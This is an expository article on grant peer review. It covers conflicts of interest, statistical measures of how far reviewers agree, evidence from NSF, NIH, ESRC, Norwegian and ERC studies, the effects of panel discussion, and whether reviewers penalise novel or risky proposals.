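| Works on the same topic, cites the applicant or belongs to the same school of thought | Keeps the reviewer's vote, and adds a reviewer from outside that school |
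| Any of the first two rows, but knows something essential that no one else available does | Takes written evidence from the reviewer, who has no vote |

If the applicant is a close associate of a panel member, the funder should send the application to another panel, as NIH does with members' own applications. In Sweden, such applicants still had an advantage when only the member was recused.

An expert without a vote should answer specific questions in writing before the panel meets, not give a score or an overall opinion. The panel should know what the conflict is. The questions need to be narrow because, in Li's model, a strongly biased expert will recommend nearly everything from a friend, so the panel learns nothing from the recommendation. A factual answer can still be useful if someone else can check it. Suppose a rival says that the antibody the project depends on also binds to the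 wrong protein. If the rival can point to a published test, a neutral reviewer can read it and decide whether the project has a problem. If there is no test, the panel can ask the applicant for one before scoring the proposal.

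## How far reviewers agree and how many are needed

Even carefully chosen reviewers often score the same proposal differently. One NIH reviewer may give it a 2 and another a 5, and the agency must make one decision from both scores. How serious this is depends on how large the differences usually are and how quickly they average out as more people review the proposal.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the correlation between two reviewers. If both score the same set of proposals, and X and Y are their scores, the correlation is:

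r = covariance of X and Y ÷ (standard deviation of X × standard deviation of Y)

The covariance is positive when proposals that one reviewer rates above average tend to be rated above average by the other. Dividing by the standard deviations, which measure how widely each reviewer's scores spread, keeps r between −1 and 1. An r of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion, while an r of 0 means one reviewer's score does not help predict the other's.

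In practice different people read each proposal, so many studies use the intraclass correlation, which treats reviewers as random draws from a pool. In this model a score is the sum of an overall average, an amount that belongs to the proposal, and an error. The proposal's amount is how far above or below average it would come out if everyone in the pool scored it. The error covers whatever makes one reviewer's score differ from that, such as strictness, taste, a misreading or a bad night's sleep. If τ² is the variance of the proposals' amounts and σ² is the variance of the errors, the intraclass correlation is:

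r = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²)

This is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. It also equals the expected correlation between the scores that two randomly chosen reviewers give the same proposals. "Error" here means only distance from the pool's average opinion, so a lone reviewer's score counts as error even when that reviewer is right and everyone else is wrong.

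### Single reviewers and groups of reviewers

The best-known early experiment on NSF's reviews was published in *Science* in 1981, and *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review* (Harnad, 1985) examines it in detail. Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon took 50 recent proposals from each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of them. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences then repeated NSF's postal reviews with new reviewers, again using three or four per proposal on average. The average ratings from the old and new reviewers correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields, respectively.

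Cole and colleagues then ranked the proposals in each field by each set of ratings. A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, compared with the half expected by chance. The team therefore concluded that a proposal's outcome depended about half on its merits and its author and half on luck in which reviewers it was assigned.

Harnad objected that these "reversals" only restate the correlations more dramatically. The arithmetic supports this, since if two bell-shaped sets of scores have a correlation of 0.62, about 29% of proposals will be in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other. Harnad also pointed out that NSF's program officers read the reviewers' comments as well as their ratings, so a change of rank would not always have changed the decision.

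Studies of single reviewers have found much lower correlations. *Are peer-reviews of grant proposals reliable?* (Jerrim and de Vries, 2020) analysed 15,047 reviews of 4,144 proposals to Britain's Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), whose reviewers give an overall grade from 1 (poor) to 6 (outstanding). The correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal was about 0.2. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found intraclass correlations between 0.18 and 0.29, depending on the funder.

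The gap between 0.2 and 0.6 is smaller than it looks, because the NSF figures compare averages of several reviewers. Averaging leaves the proposal's amount alone but lets some of the errors cancel. If n reviewers make independent errors, the variance of their average error is σ²/n, so the reliability of their average score is:

R = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Dividing the top and bottom by τ² + σ² replaces τ² with r and σ² with 1 − r:

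R = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. R is also the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of n reviewers.

The NSF data provide a check on the formula. In solid-state physics, the variance between proposals was 24.3 and the variance between reviewers of the same proposal was 48.9, which makes r about 0.33. With four reviewers, the formula gives 0.67, and the observed correlation between the two sets of averages was 0.62. NSF's reviewers therefore agreed somewhat better than the ESRC's, but r was still far below 0.6.

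Now suppose that r is 0.24, which is typical of the Norwegian funders and is also the figure for reviewers in UK data from 2026, where panellists reached 0.38. Three reviewers then give:

R = (3 × 0.24) ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.24) = 0.72 ÷ 1.48 = 0.49

To find how many reviewers a funder needs for a given reliability, one solves the formula for n. For a reliability of 0.8, a common standard for dependable measurement:

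n = R(1 − r) ÷ (r(1 − R)) = (0.8 × 0.76) ÷ (0.24 × 0.2) = 12.7

The funder would need 13 reviewers for every proposal. Hesselberg and colleagues aimed for a slightly lower standard of 0.75 and estimated that the Norwegian funders would need between 8 and 14. Those funders used between 3 and 5 on average.

### Two panels, twenty awards

To see what a reliability of 0.49 means in practice, suppose two panels of three reviewers score the same 100 proposals and each panel funds its top 20. If each panel's average scores follow a bell curve, it funds the proposals it scores more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. When the two panels' scores have a correlation of 0.49, the chance that a proposal clears this line on both panels is about 0.086. The panels would therefore agree on 8.6 of their 20 awards, on average, compared with four if they chose at random.

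| Reviewers on each panel | Reliability | Awards in common, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 6.0 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 12.2 |
| 13 | 0.80 | 13.0 |

By this estimate, NSF's decision to lower its minimum from three reviews to two would mean about one fewer shared award in 20 for proposals that get only the minimum. The loss is modest because three reviewers were not very reliable to begin with. Even panels of 13 would disagree about seven of their 20 awards, because a bell curve puts many proposals close to the cut-off, where small differences in score can move them across it.

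For a given correlation between their scores, two groups of reviewers agree on a smaller share of awards when funding is more competitive. With a correlation of 0.62, they would agree on about 71% of their awards if each funded half of the proposals, but only about half if each funded a fifth. Cole, Cole and Simon split their proposals in half in their 1981 study, so their figure of 25% reversals would be optimistic for a scheme that rejects four applicants out of five.

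Researchers seem to have a fair idea of how far reviewers agree. The survey in *Can't We Do Better?* asked them to imagine two panels of ten experts, each picking 20 proposals from the same 100. More than half expected the panels to disagree about at least half of the awards, which is less agreement than the table shows. In an earlier survey with the same question, the most common answer was that the panels would share 15 awards, which is more agreement than the table shows.

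Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, looked for the same kind of luck in real decisions. In 2009 Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council put 2,705 proposals before 45 panels of seven to 13 members and averaged the members' scores, according to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*. Graves and colleagues repeatedly redrew those scores at random to see how often each proposal would have won. In these draws, 255 proposals always won, 788 sometimes won and 1,662 never won. The council had funded 620 proposals, so about three-fifths of the winners could have lost with a slightly different set of scores from their own panel. The true share may be higher, because the redraws don't include the scores that other reviewers would have given.

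### Studying only good proposals

The lowest estimates of agreement come from experiments with NIH applications. In 2018 a team led by Elizabeth Pier at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reported on 43 reviewers who had assessed 25 real applications under NIH's instructions. The intraclass correlation was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14. The team found no agreement in the written critiques either. According to the university's account, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, the team had to simulate the process because records of real reviews were not available.

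In a larger experiment, reported in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) found only slight agreement between reviewers. They had 412 scientists each review three of 48 R01 applications, so that each application received about 26 reviews, far more than any funder would collect. The reviewers expected a conference call to follow, but none took place. Forscher and colleagues estimated that three reviewers would give a reliability of only 0.2 for the overall impact score, and that it would take 12 to reach 0.5. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this implies a correlation of about 0.08 between single reviewers. At that level of agreement, two panels of three reviewers that each made 20 awards would have fewer than six in common.

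Both experiments used only applications that NIH eventually funded, because the researchers found them through its public database, which doesn't list rejected ones. Some were early versions that NIH had turned down before the applicants revised them, but nearly all the truly weak applications were missing, and this lowers measured agreement. For example, if τ² is 1 and σ² is 2 across all applications, r is 0.33. If the better applications differ less from each other and have a τ² of only 0.2, r among them is 0.2 ÷ 2.2, or 0.09, even though the reviewers are just as careful and σ² is still 2.

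Complete sets of applications give higher figures. In a random sample of 2,076 R01 applications that NIH received between 2014 and 2016, including the worst ones, the intraclass correlation between single reviewers before discussion was 0.34, and the average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.61. For 72 biomedical proposals to another programme, the figures were 0.37 and 0.64. Among only the best-scoring 70% or so of either set, the correlation drops to about zero. With only two or three reviews per proposal, the usual statistical methods can also give an estimate of exactly zero when the true correlation is somewhat higher.

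| Applications | Correlation between single reviewers |
|---|---|
| 25 NIH applications, all eventually funded | 0 |
| 48 NIH applications, all eventually funded (Forscher and colleagues) | about 0.08 |
| ESRC proposals, funded and rejected (Jerrim and de Vries) | about 0.2 |
| Proposals to four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 |
| Random sample of 2,076 NIH applications | 0.34 |

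The objection rules out the claim that NIH review as a whole is a lottery, but it probably does not explain all of the low figures. The 70% test selects the best applications using the same scores whose agreement it then measures, which exaggerates the drop. An application can get into the selected group because one reviewer's enthusiasm made up for another's doubts, so the selection adds disagreement. The two experiments relied on NIH's earlier decisions for selection and then collected new scores. If a separate set of reviewers with a reliability of 0.61 picked the top 18%, the correlation between new reviewers should fall from 0.34 to about 0.2, assuming bell curves. The experiments found a correlation less than half that size.

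Reviewers whose scores are close together can also look inconsistent if the proposals vary little in quality. At the Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers were on average only 0.54 points from a proposal's mean score on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.66 at the Norwegian Cancer Society. Yet the intraclass correlation was lower at the foundation (0.18, compared with 0.29 at the society) because nearly all its proposals received similar scores. If many proposals score about 6, reviewers can agree closely on each one and still give the funder little help in choosing among them. A narrow range of quality may also explain why Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), who measured the distance between scores too, reported high agreement among reviewers of European Union fellowships and training networks in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*. They suggested that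 the high quality of the submissions might be part of the explanation.

A funder that supports one proposal in five makes most of its difficult decisions among the top-scoring applications. Gallo and colleagues found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time for weaker applications, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. NIH tells reviewers to score each application on a scale that covers everything the agency might receive, so they have little reason to think hard about the difference between two excellent ones. Reviewers might agree more often if they were asked to compare the best applications directly, but these studies did not test that.

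### Where the disagreement comes from

Two people reviewing a proposed trial of a new blood-pressure drug might score it differently for several reasons. One might notice that too many patients are likely to drop out, while the other misses it. Both might notice, but one takes off half a point and the other takes off three. Or they might agree completely that the design is weak and the question important, but one of them cares more about design.

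There is some evidence for all of these. Forscher and colleagues counted how often reviewers used nine kinds of words, such as praise, criticism and terms for ability. The counts differed so much between reviewers of the same application that it would take at least 86 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. Counting words is a crude way to tell whether two people saw the same flaw, as Forscher and colleagues acknowledge. One reviewer may write "underpowered" and the other "too few mice".

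Pier's team found stronger evidence that reviewers convert flaws into scores differently. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they had listed more weaknesses, but different reviewers gave very different scores for the same number of weaknesses. In one of the simulated panels, a member told a reviewer that his lukewarm summary sounded more like a 5 than the better score of 4 he had given. He replied by listing the application's strengths, and said he would give it a 2 if the applicants fixed its main problem. She asked whether the 4 was meant to encourage them, and he said yes, which a colleague could not have known from the number alone.

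Tom Stafford, who helped evaluate a trial of distributed peer review at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, attributes most of the disagreement among reviewers to differing criteria. *Applicants as reviewers* reports that applicants in the trial wrote 1,387 reviews of 140 proposals. In *Distributed Peer Review*, Stafford says that scores varied so much that no number of extra reviewers would have produced a stable ranking. This can't be true if the reviewers are independent draws from a fixed pool and the proposals differ at all, because the average scores must eventually settle. But it may well be true of any number of reviewers a foundation could recruit. Stafford guesses that some reviewers mainly judged methods, others the possible benefits and others the chance of failure. If so, a very large panel would produce a stable ranking, but that ranking would depend on the mix of reviewers in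 the pool.

Some reviewers are also stricter than others, but Hesselberg and colleagues found that rescaling everyone's scores to the same average would reduce disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular proposals. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, specialists chosen for their knowledge of the topic disagreed about 15% more than other reviewers did. Reviewers assigned to assess the proposal in depth disagreed about 6% less. The specialists may have received harder proposals, so their higher disagreement doesn't prove that expertise causes disagreement, but it does make it harder to attribute disagreement to reviewers not knowing the subject.

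Training can help reviewers score more consistently. Sattler, McKnight and colleagues (2015), in *Grant Peer Review*, asked 75 public health professors to score short descriptions of proposals on NIH's scale. Those who had watched a brief training video, both novices and experienced reviewers, agreed more with each other and chose the correct score more often. But the descriptions already stated each proposal's strengths and weaknesses, so the video mainly taught reviewers to turn these into a number and could not teach them to spot a flaw like the drop-out problem in the blood-pressure trial. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review of ten controlled trials of reviewer training, covering both grant and journal review, which found no clear evidence that any training method works.

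Stephen Cole thought that much of the disagreement would persist under any procedure. In *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, he argues that scientists in every discipline agree far less about work at the research frontier than about established knowledge, and that low reliability in peer review reflects this. Since proposals are all about frontier work, if Cole is right, better instructions can remove some careless disagreement, but reviewers will still disagree about the science.

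### Whether discussion helps

Most of these figures describe reviewers working alone, but many funders then bring reviewers together to discuss the proposals. They hope discussion will move everyone toward the right score. To test this, a funder needs at least two panels that discuss the same proposals, because members of a single panel may agree only because they influenced each other.

In 2012, Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, and both panels assessed the same 65 health research applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the scores more reliable than the reviewers' independent scores.

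For *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017), Pier, Raclaw and colleagues recruited 42 scientists for four simulated NIH panels and recorded their discussions. Three panels met in person and one met by video. The applications came from a pool of 25 on cancer, and a retired NIH official who had run real study sections assigned each one three reviewers per panel. As at NIH, each panel discussed only the half of its applications that its reviewers had scored best.

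Pier and colleagues found that reviewers on the same panel agreed much more after discussion, but that different panels agreed less with each other. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance and negative for anything below that. Among the assigned reviewers on the same panel, alpha rose from 0.090 before discussion to 0.553 afterwards. Between panels it fell from 0.231 to 0.095, and it was −0.052 when all the other members' scores were included.

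One application shows how this can happen. On each of two panels, its three reviewers began with an average score of 3.0. By the end of the first panel's discussion, the reviewers had moved to a 4. The chair then remarked that the concerns were serious and that a 4 was a very good score. All three reviewers changed to a 5, and the panel's final score was 50 on a scale from 10 to 90. The second panel gave the application a 30, and a third panel did not discuss it.

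The statistical evidence for the drift is limited. Only 12 applications were discussed by more than one panel, and the increase in the gap between panels was borderline significant (p = 0.051). All 25 applications had also eventually won funding, so the earlier objection about a narrow range of quality applies. The two experiments do support the conclusion that agreement within a panel is poor evidence of reliability, and in neither did discussion bring separate panels closer together.

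In the terms of the formula, discussion can replace separate errors with a shared one. If the panel's shared error has variance ω², the reliability of its average becomes:

R = τ² ÷ (τ² + ω² + σ²/n)

Adding members reduces only the last term. Suppose τ² is 0.24 and σ² is 0.76, as in the earlier example, and discussion adds a shared error of 0.1. Three reviewers then have a reliability of 0.40 instead of 0.49, and no panel, however large, can exceed 0.71. Discussion should also reduce σ² by clearing up misunderstandings, so it could raise or lower reliability overall. Panel members who did not review the application are especially likely to share the assigned reviewers' errors. NIH expects them to score within the range set by the three assigned reviewers or to announce that they are going outside it. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin,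 Kopstein and Janice, 2010) found that they tend to follow those reviewers closely.

Discussion may also affect funding decisions less than its prominence suggests. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Some of those moves could be very valuable. If one member knows that another laboratory has already run the experiment and it failed, the panel should change its score, even though a panel without that member would not. That change would reduce agreement between panels but improve the decision. None of these studies can measure how often this happens, because nobody knows the correct scores.

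### Reviewers who ought to differ

Harnad thinks funders should not want perfect agreement, because disagreement is a healthy and informative part of science. A funder often picks reviewers because they know different things. For the blood-pressure trial, it might choose a statistician, who gives a poor score because of the drop-outs, and a cardiologist, who gives an excellent one because doctors badly need the drug. Both could be right, but an intraclass correlation would count the gap between their scores as error. Replacing the statistician with a second cardiologist would increase agreement but make the review worse.

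This argument can be tested. If reviewers differ because they have complementary expertise, two panels with the same mix of experts should agree with each other much better than their individual members do. For example, each panel would have a worried statistician and a keen cardiologist, so the panels' average scores would be about the same. The Spearman–Brown formula, which treats all differences as random, would then underestimate how well the panels agree.

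The available figures don't show this. In the simulated NIH panels, whose organiser had spread expertise evenly, the agreement between single reviewers was 0.084. From that, the formula predicts 0.22 for averages of three reviewers, and the panels' preliminary averages reached 0.231. In NSF's solid-state physics programme, the formula predicted 0.67 and the result was 0.62. Neither experiment matched reviewers one for one by speciality, so some complementary disagreement could have gone undetected. But in both, the reviewers' differences behaved much like random ones. A funder that defends its low agreement as a sign of diverse expertise should have to show that a second, equally diverse panel would reach similar decisions.

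The argument gives funders a good reason to keep the parts of a review separate. If the statistician scores the design and the cardiologist scores the importance of the question, the program officer can see that a difference between their scores isn't a disagreement. But separate scores aren't necessarily more reliable. In Forscher and colleagues' experiment, the significance of the research was one of the hardest criteria to agree on, and reaching a reliability of 0.5 would have taken at least 17 reviewers. Reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they could count papers and past grants. NIH dropped the full scale for that criterion in 2025, which may still be the right choice, since even a reliable count of past grants can be a poor guide to the next project.

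### Spending a limited number of reviews

The first few reviewers add the most. With a correlation of 0.24, going from three to five raises reliability by 0.12, while the next eight reviewers together add 0.19. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites one earlier study that found five evaluators to be the best compromise between consistency and effort, and another, by Graves and colleagues, that found panels of about ten to be the most reliable. Most funders that recruit outside experts could not get ten reviewers for every proposal. For NIH's 66,697 applications in 2024, going from three written reviews to ten would require about 467,000 more reviews.

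No realistic number of reviewers can reliably separate proposals of nearly equal merit. If reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of one point, the average of three has a standard error of 0.58 points. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 100 reviewers, and 0.05 takes 400. Jerrim and de Vries cite a similar estimate by Kaplan, Lacetera and Kaplan, who concluded that the distinctions funders commonly make would need hundreds or even thousands of reviewers per proposal. An agency that funds a proposal with an average of 2.3 and rejects one with 2.4 is mostly acting on chance, which is one reason some people propose lotteries for such cases.

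Extra reviews also help only if the funder can trust them and averages them. The ESRC let applicants nominate reviewers, and Jerrim and de Vries found that these reviewers nearly always gave high grades, which had almost no correlation with the grades from independent reviewers. Their high grades were still strongly associated with winning a grant. A third review from a nominee therefore added almost no information about the proposal, but it could affect the result.

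Jerrim and de Vries also found that a single negative review lowered the chance of funding from about 55% to about 25%, even when the other reviewers had rated the proposal highly. If a funder rejects most proposals that receive one bad review, adding reviewers can make its decisions worse. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 15% chance of disliking a good proposal. The chance that at least one dislikes it is 39% with three reviewers and 62% with six. Adding reviewers makes the average score more reliable, but it also tends to make the lowest score lower.

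A funder with 300 reviews to allocate among 100 proposals could divide them unevenly instead of giving each proposal three. It could start with two each, set aside the 50 proposals that look weakest, and use the remaining 100 reviews to give the others two more each. Those proposals would then have four reviews each, with a combined reliability, by the formula, of about 0.56 across the full range of quality. The drawback is that half of the proposals would be set aside after only two reviews, which have a combined reliability of 0.39.

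## Keeping risky proposals from being screened out

Extra reviewers make a funder's decisions depend less on luck, but they can't correct a mistake that most reviewers share. Scientists have long complained of one such mistake, conservatism, a tendency to score novel or risky proposals below their expected value.

### Novelty, risk and disagreement

People who make this complaint often confuse three properties of a proposal. Novelty is how far the idea departs from earlier work. Risk here means the chance that the project will fail. Disagreement is how widely the reviewers' scores vary. A proposal can have any one of these without the other two.

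Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, give examples in which novelty, risk and reward don't go together. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in 1984 that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the idea was fairly easy to test. They found the bacterium in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. In the race to make insulin with recombinant DNA in the late 1970s, the basic gene-splicing technique already existed, but a team could easily have failed to get the protein to fold properly, or lost to a rival. A large reward doesn't always require a large risk. The Human Genome Project was very likely to succeed when it began, and scientists already expected it to be extremely useful.

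Disagreement among reviewers is different from both novelty and the chance of failure, since two reviewers may agree that a project will probably fail. It is also much the easiest of the three to measure, because the funder already has the scores. Measuring novelty requires a search of the earlier literature, and nobody can observe a single project's chance of failure, even after the project ends.

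### A long shot and a safe bet

Suppose a safe project will certainly produce a result worth 1, while a long shot has a 10% chance of producing one worth 20 and a 90% chance of producing nothing. The long shot's expected value is 0.1 × 20, or 2, twice that of the safe project. Twenty safe projects would give the funder a total of 20, and twenty long shots would give it 40 on average. If the long shots succeed or fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the funder has about an 88% chance of getting at least as much from twenty long shots as from twenty safe projects.

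A panel that takes the proposals one at a time and asks whether each will work instead picks the safe project in all twenty cases, because the risky one will probably produce nothing. Its predictions are all reasonable, but the funder ends up with 20 instead of an average of 40. Applicants have even more reason to be cautious, because a laboratory with one grant can't spread its risk over twenty projects.

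But the example assumes that the projects fail independently and that someone knows the odds are about 10%. If all twenty projects relied on the same untested technique, they might fail together, and the chance of any success could be as low as 10%. If the odds are 5%, the long shot is worth no more than the safe project, and at 3% it is worth much less. A reviewer can probably tell a 10% chance from a 90% chance, but perhaps not from a 3% chance. A funder that wants good long shots therefore needs a way to screen out the hopeless ones, and Azoulay and Greenblatt accept that this may justify a somewhat higher bar for risky projects.

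### How ordinary review favours safe projects

Averaging can give one doubtful reviewer something close to a veto. Suppose three reviewers' scores decide an NIH application, and the institute funds those that average 2.0 or better. If two reviewers think the application is exceptional and give it a 1, the best possible score, it will still be funded if the third gives it a 4. A 5 would make the average 2.33, and the application would be rejected because the other two can't score it any higher to compensate. This may partly explain why a single negative review did so much damage to proposals at Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. Averaging hurts risky proposals in particular only if they get more mixed scores than safe ones do, and the evidence for that is weaker than many people assume.

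Reviewers can also defend a criticism to colleagues more easily than a belief that an idea could open up a new field, because they can point to a flaw such as a missing control in the proposal itself. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021) tested whether criticism carries more weight than praise. In two competitions at an American medical school, 369 evaluators scored 97 proposals. Each evaluator then saw a range of invented scores attributed to other reviewers and could revise the original score. Compared with evaluators who saw scores like their own, those who saw worse scores lowered theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw better scores raised theirs by 0.45.

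Part of that gap comes from the design, because evaluators who started near the top of the scale could not see higher scores and those near the bottom could not see lower ones. Evaluators who started in the middle could see either, and they lowered their scores by 0.63 points after seeing lower ones and raised them by 0.56 after seeing higher ones. The gap widened when Lane and colleagues compared the same person's reactions to different proposals, to 0.91 points down and 0.51 up. The written explanations fit the idea that criticism prompts a search for more faults. Evaluators who had seen lower scores wrote mostly about the proposal, especially its weaknesses, while some of those who had seen higher scores simply replied that they trusted their own judgment.

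In 160 cases, the invented scores happened to match the other reviewers' actual scores. Evaluators lowered their scores in 25% of these cases and raised them in 9%. But Lane and colleagues did not measure how risky the proposals were, so their results are evidence of conservatism only if risky proposals have more visible weaknesses than safe ones. That is plausible, but they did not test it.

Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found no such asymmetry in a different task. They showed 313 NIH-funded scientists sets of invented review scores and asked them which projects to fund. Replacing a middling score with the worst possible one hurt a project about as much as replacing it with the best possible one helped. Both findings may be right, because Carson's participants were looking at other people's scores, whereas Lane's evaluators had just committed to scores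 of their own and may have worried that they had missed something.

When money is scarce, any doubt about a proposal hurts its chances more. A funder that can support half of its applicants will support some with an obvious weakness, but one that can support a tenth may spend everything on proposals nobody objected to. When he was director of NIH, Francis Collins said that the conservatism of peer review "invariably worsens when funding is very tight." Carson and colleagues tested this on another 250 scientists, who each chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. The cut made them more cautious, and they tended to drop a project whose scores were more spread out than those of the projects they kept. But when the budget grew and they could add a fifth project, they showed no preference for spread-out scores.

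When reviewers judge feasibility, they often reward work that is already half done. In *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, Trattner and LaRosa (2026) imagine a researcher who wants to know how well AI-driven news systems serve a language with few speakers. The researcher has no dataset, no agreed measure of success and no news organisation ready to take part. A competitor proposes to study a widely used English-language system and already has data and preliminary results. A panel could reasonably call the second project more feasible. But if panels always decide this way, nobody will study the smaller language because nobody has studied it before.

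An applicant with convincing pilot data has often already completed the most uncertain part of the project with money from another source. Trattner and LaRosa cite a 2018 study in which Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt compared early-career Dutch applicants with nearly identical scores on either side of the funding line. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The results of the first grant did not explain the difference. Trattner and LaRosa expect panels to rely even more on preliminary data and track records now that AI has made well-written applications less informative.

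Applicants respond to all this before any reviewer sees their work. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite a survey of scientists funded by Fast Grants, a private programme, in which 78% said they would change their research significantly if funding agencies' demands did not constrain them. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers look for the causes of risk aversion among applicants and agencies as well as on panels. Studies of submitted proposals will miss some of the problem because they can't include ideas that scientists never submitted.

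### Whether reviewers penalise novelty

Researchers have studied novelty more than risk, largely because a computer can compare a proposal with everything published before it. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, made this comparison in the same experiment that found specialists to be harsher reviewers. At an American medical school, 142 researchers each scored about 15 of 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. A librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau's team calculated the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature. For example, a proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if six are new, the share is 9%.

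Among the less novel proposals, a little more novelty improved the scores, but the most novel fifth of all proposals scored markedly worse. A straight line fitted to all the proposals falls by about 2.7 points on a ten-point scale from the least novel to the most novel. Scores differed by only about one point between evaluators whose expertise was closest to the proposal's topic and those whose expertise was furthest from it.

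Random assignment makes the result about distance trustworthy, but not the result about novelty, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. The 2.7-point estimate depends on statistical controls for the topic, the applicant's record and the form of the proposal, which Boudreau and colleagues had for only 689 of the 2,130 evaluations. Without controls, novelty and scores were almost unrelated (correlation of −0.03). The adjusted estimate may still be the better one, but it deserves more caution than a penalty visible in the raw scores. Boudreau and colleagues also could not rule out that very novel proposals are of lower quality on average.

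They also found that specialists were not especially hard on novel proposals, so replacing them with generalists would not remove the penalty. The scores of novel proposals were no more spread out than those of conventional ones, and on the adjusted figures evaluators rated the most novel proposals lower. Averaging therefore can't explain the penalty in this experiment, and a funder would not have found the novel proposals by looking for ones that evaluators disagreed about.

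The European Research Council is a useful test because the European Union founded it in 2007 to support "high risk/high gain" research. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022), in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, studied a sample of 10,036 applications from the council's first seven years. They counted an applicant's record as highly novel if it included a recent paper in the top 1% of its field for citing unusual combinations of journals. Among applicants with similar publication and citation records, those with such a paper were less likely to win a grant. The estimate implies that an applicant's chance would fall from 10% to about 7%. The penalty looked larger for early-career applicants, but the difference from other applicants was well within the margin of error.

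As in the medical school experiment, the raw success rates show no strong overall penalty for novelty, but here the reason is clearer. Applicants with a highly novel paper were also more likely to have a highly cited one, which ERC panels rewarded, and this hid the disadvantage. However, the measure describes applicants' past papers, not their proposals, and someone with an unusual paper may have proposed something routine. The title of the journal version, *Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (Veugelers, Wang and Stephan, 2025), no longer calls the research "risky".

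Science|Business reported that the study also attributes the penalty for novelty to overloaded panels taking shortcuts. That explanation fits only some of the results. Highly cited applicants were penalized for their novelty in the ERC's first stage, when panels screen large numbers of applications quickly, but not in the second, when they read the full proposals. Among applicants without a highly cited paper, the penalty appeared in the second stage instead.

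Other studies have found that reviewers favour novelty. Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) examined submissions to 49 scientific journals and found that manuscripts in the top fifth for novelty had an acceptance rate 6.5 percentage points higher than those in the bottom fifth. Here too, reviewers disagreed no more about novel manuscripts than about others. Azoulay and Greenblatt found that NIH grants whose papers used newer combinations of keywords were more likely to win renewal.

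Timing may explain the difference. A manuscript reports an experiment that has already worked, and a renewal application follows several years of results, so reviewers can appreciate a new idea without guessing whether it will fail. The reviewers at the medical school had only the idea to judge. This would explain most of the pattern, though not the ERC's treatment of novel papers that applicants had already published. It would also mean that success at journals is a poor guide to how a novel idea will do in a grant competition.

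### Whether reviewers penalise risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt tried to measure risk separately from novelty. They examined which of 103,164 periods of NIH funding between 1980 and 2015 led to a renewal; 45% did. They had no direct measure of risk, so they looked for four signs of it in the papers each grant had produced.

| Sign of risk-taking | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth compared with the safest tenth |
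|---|---|
| Large gap between the most and least cited papers | 9.5 percentage points lower |
| A paper that later authors cite without citing the work it built on | 11.1 points lower |
| Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Topics that other grantees in the area were not studying | 4.0 points lower |

Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that these are correlations. Some have explanations other than panels penalizing risk. A laboratory with one celebrated paper and one that nobody cites counts as a risk-taker on the first measure, but the panel may just have been marking it down for the weak paper. The data don't distinguish between investigators whose renewal applications failed and those who never applied.

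Even a real penalty might be justified, because many risky projects deserve to fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think it was too large. First, on most of their measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and in more novel areas, where a funder knows least and has most to learn from trying things. Second, patents cited papers from risky renewed grants more often than papers from safe ones, as one would expect if panels had held risky projects to a higher standard and renewed only the better ones. On one of the four measures, however, this pattern reversed when they adjusted for the grant's earlier output.

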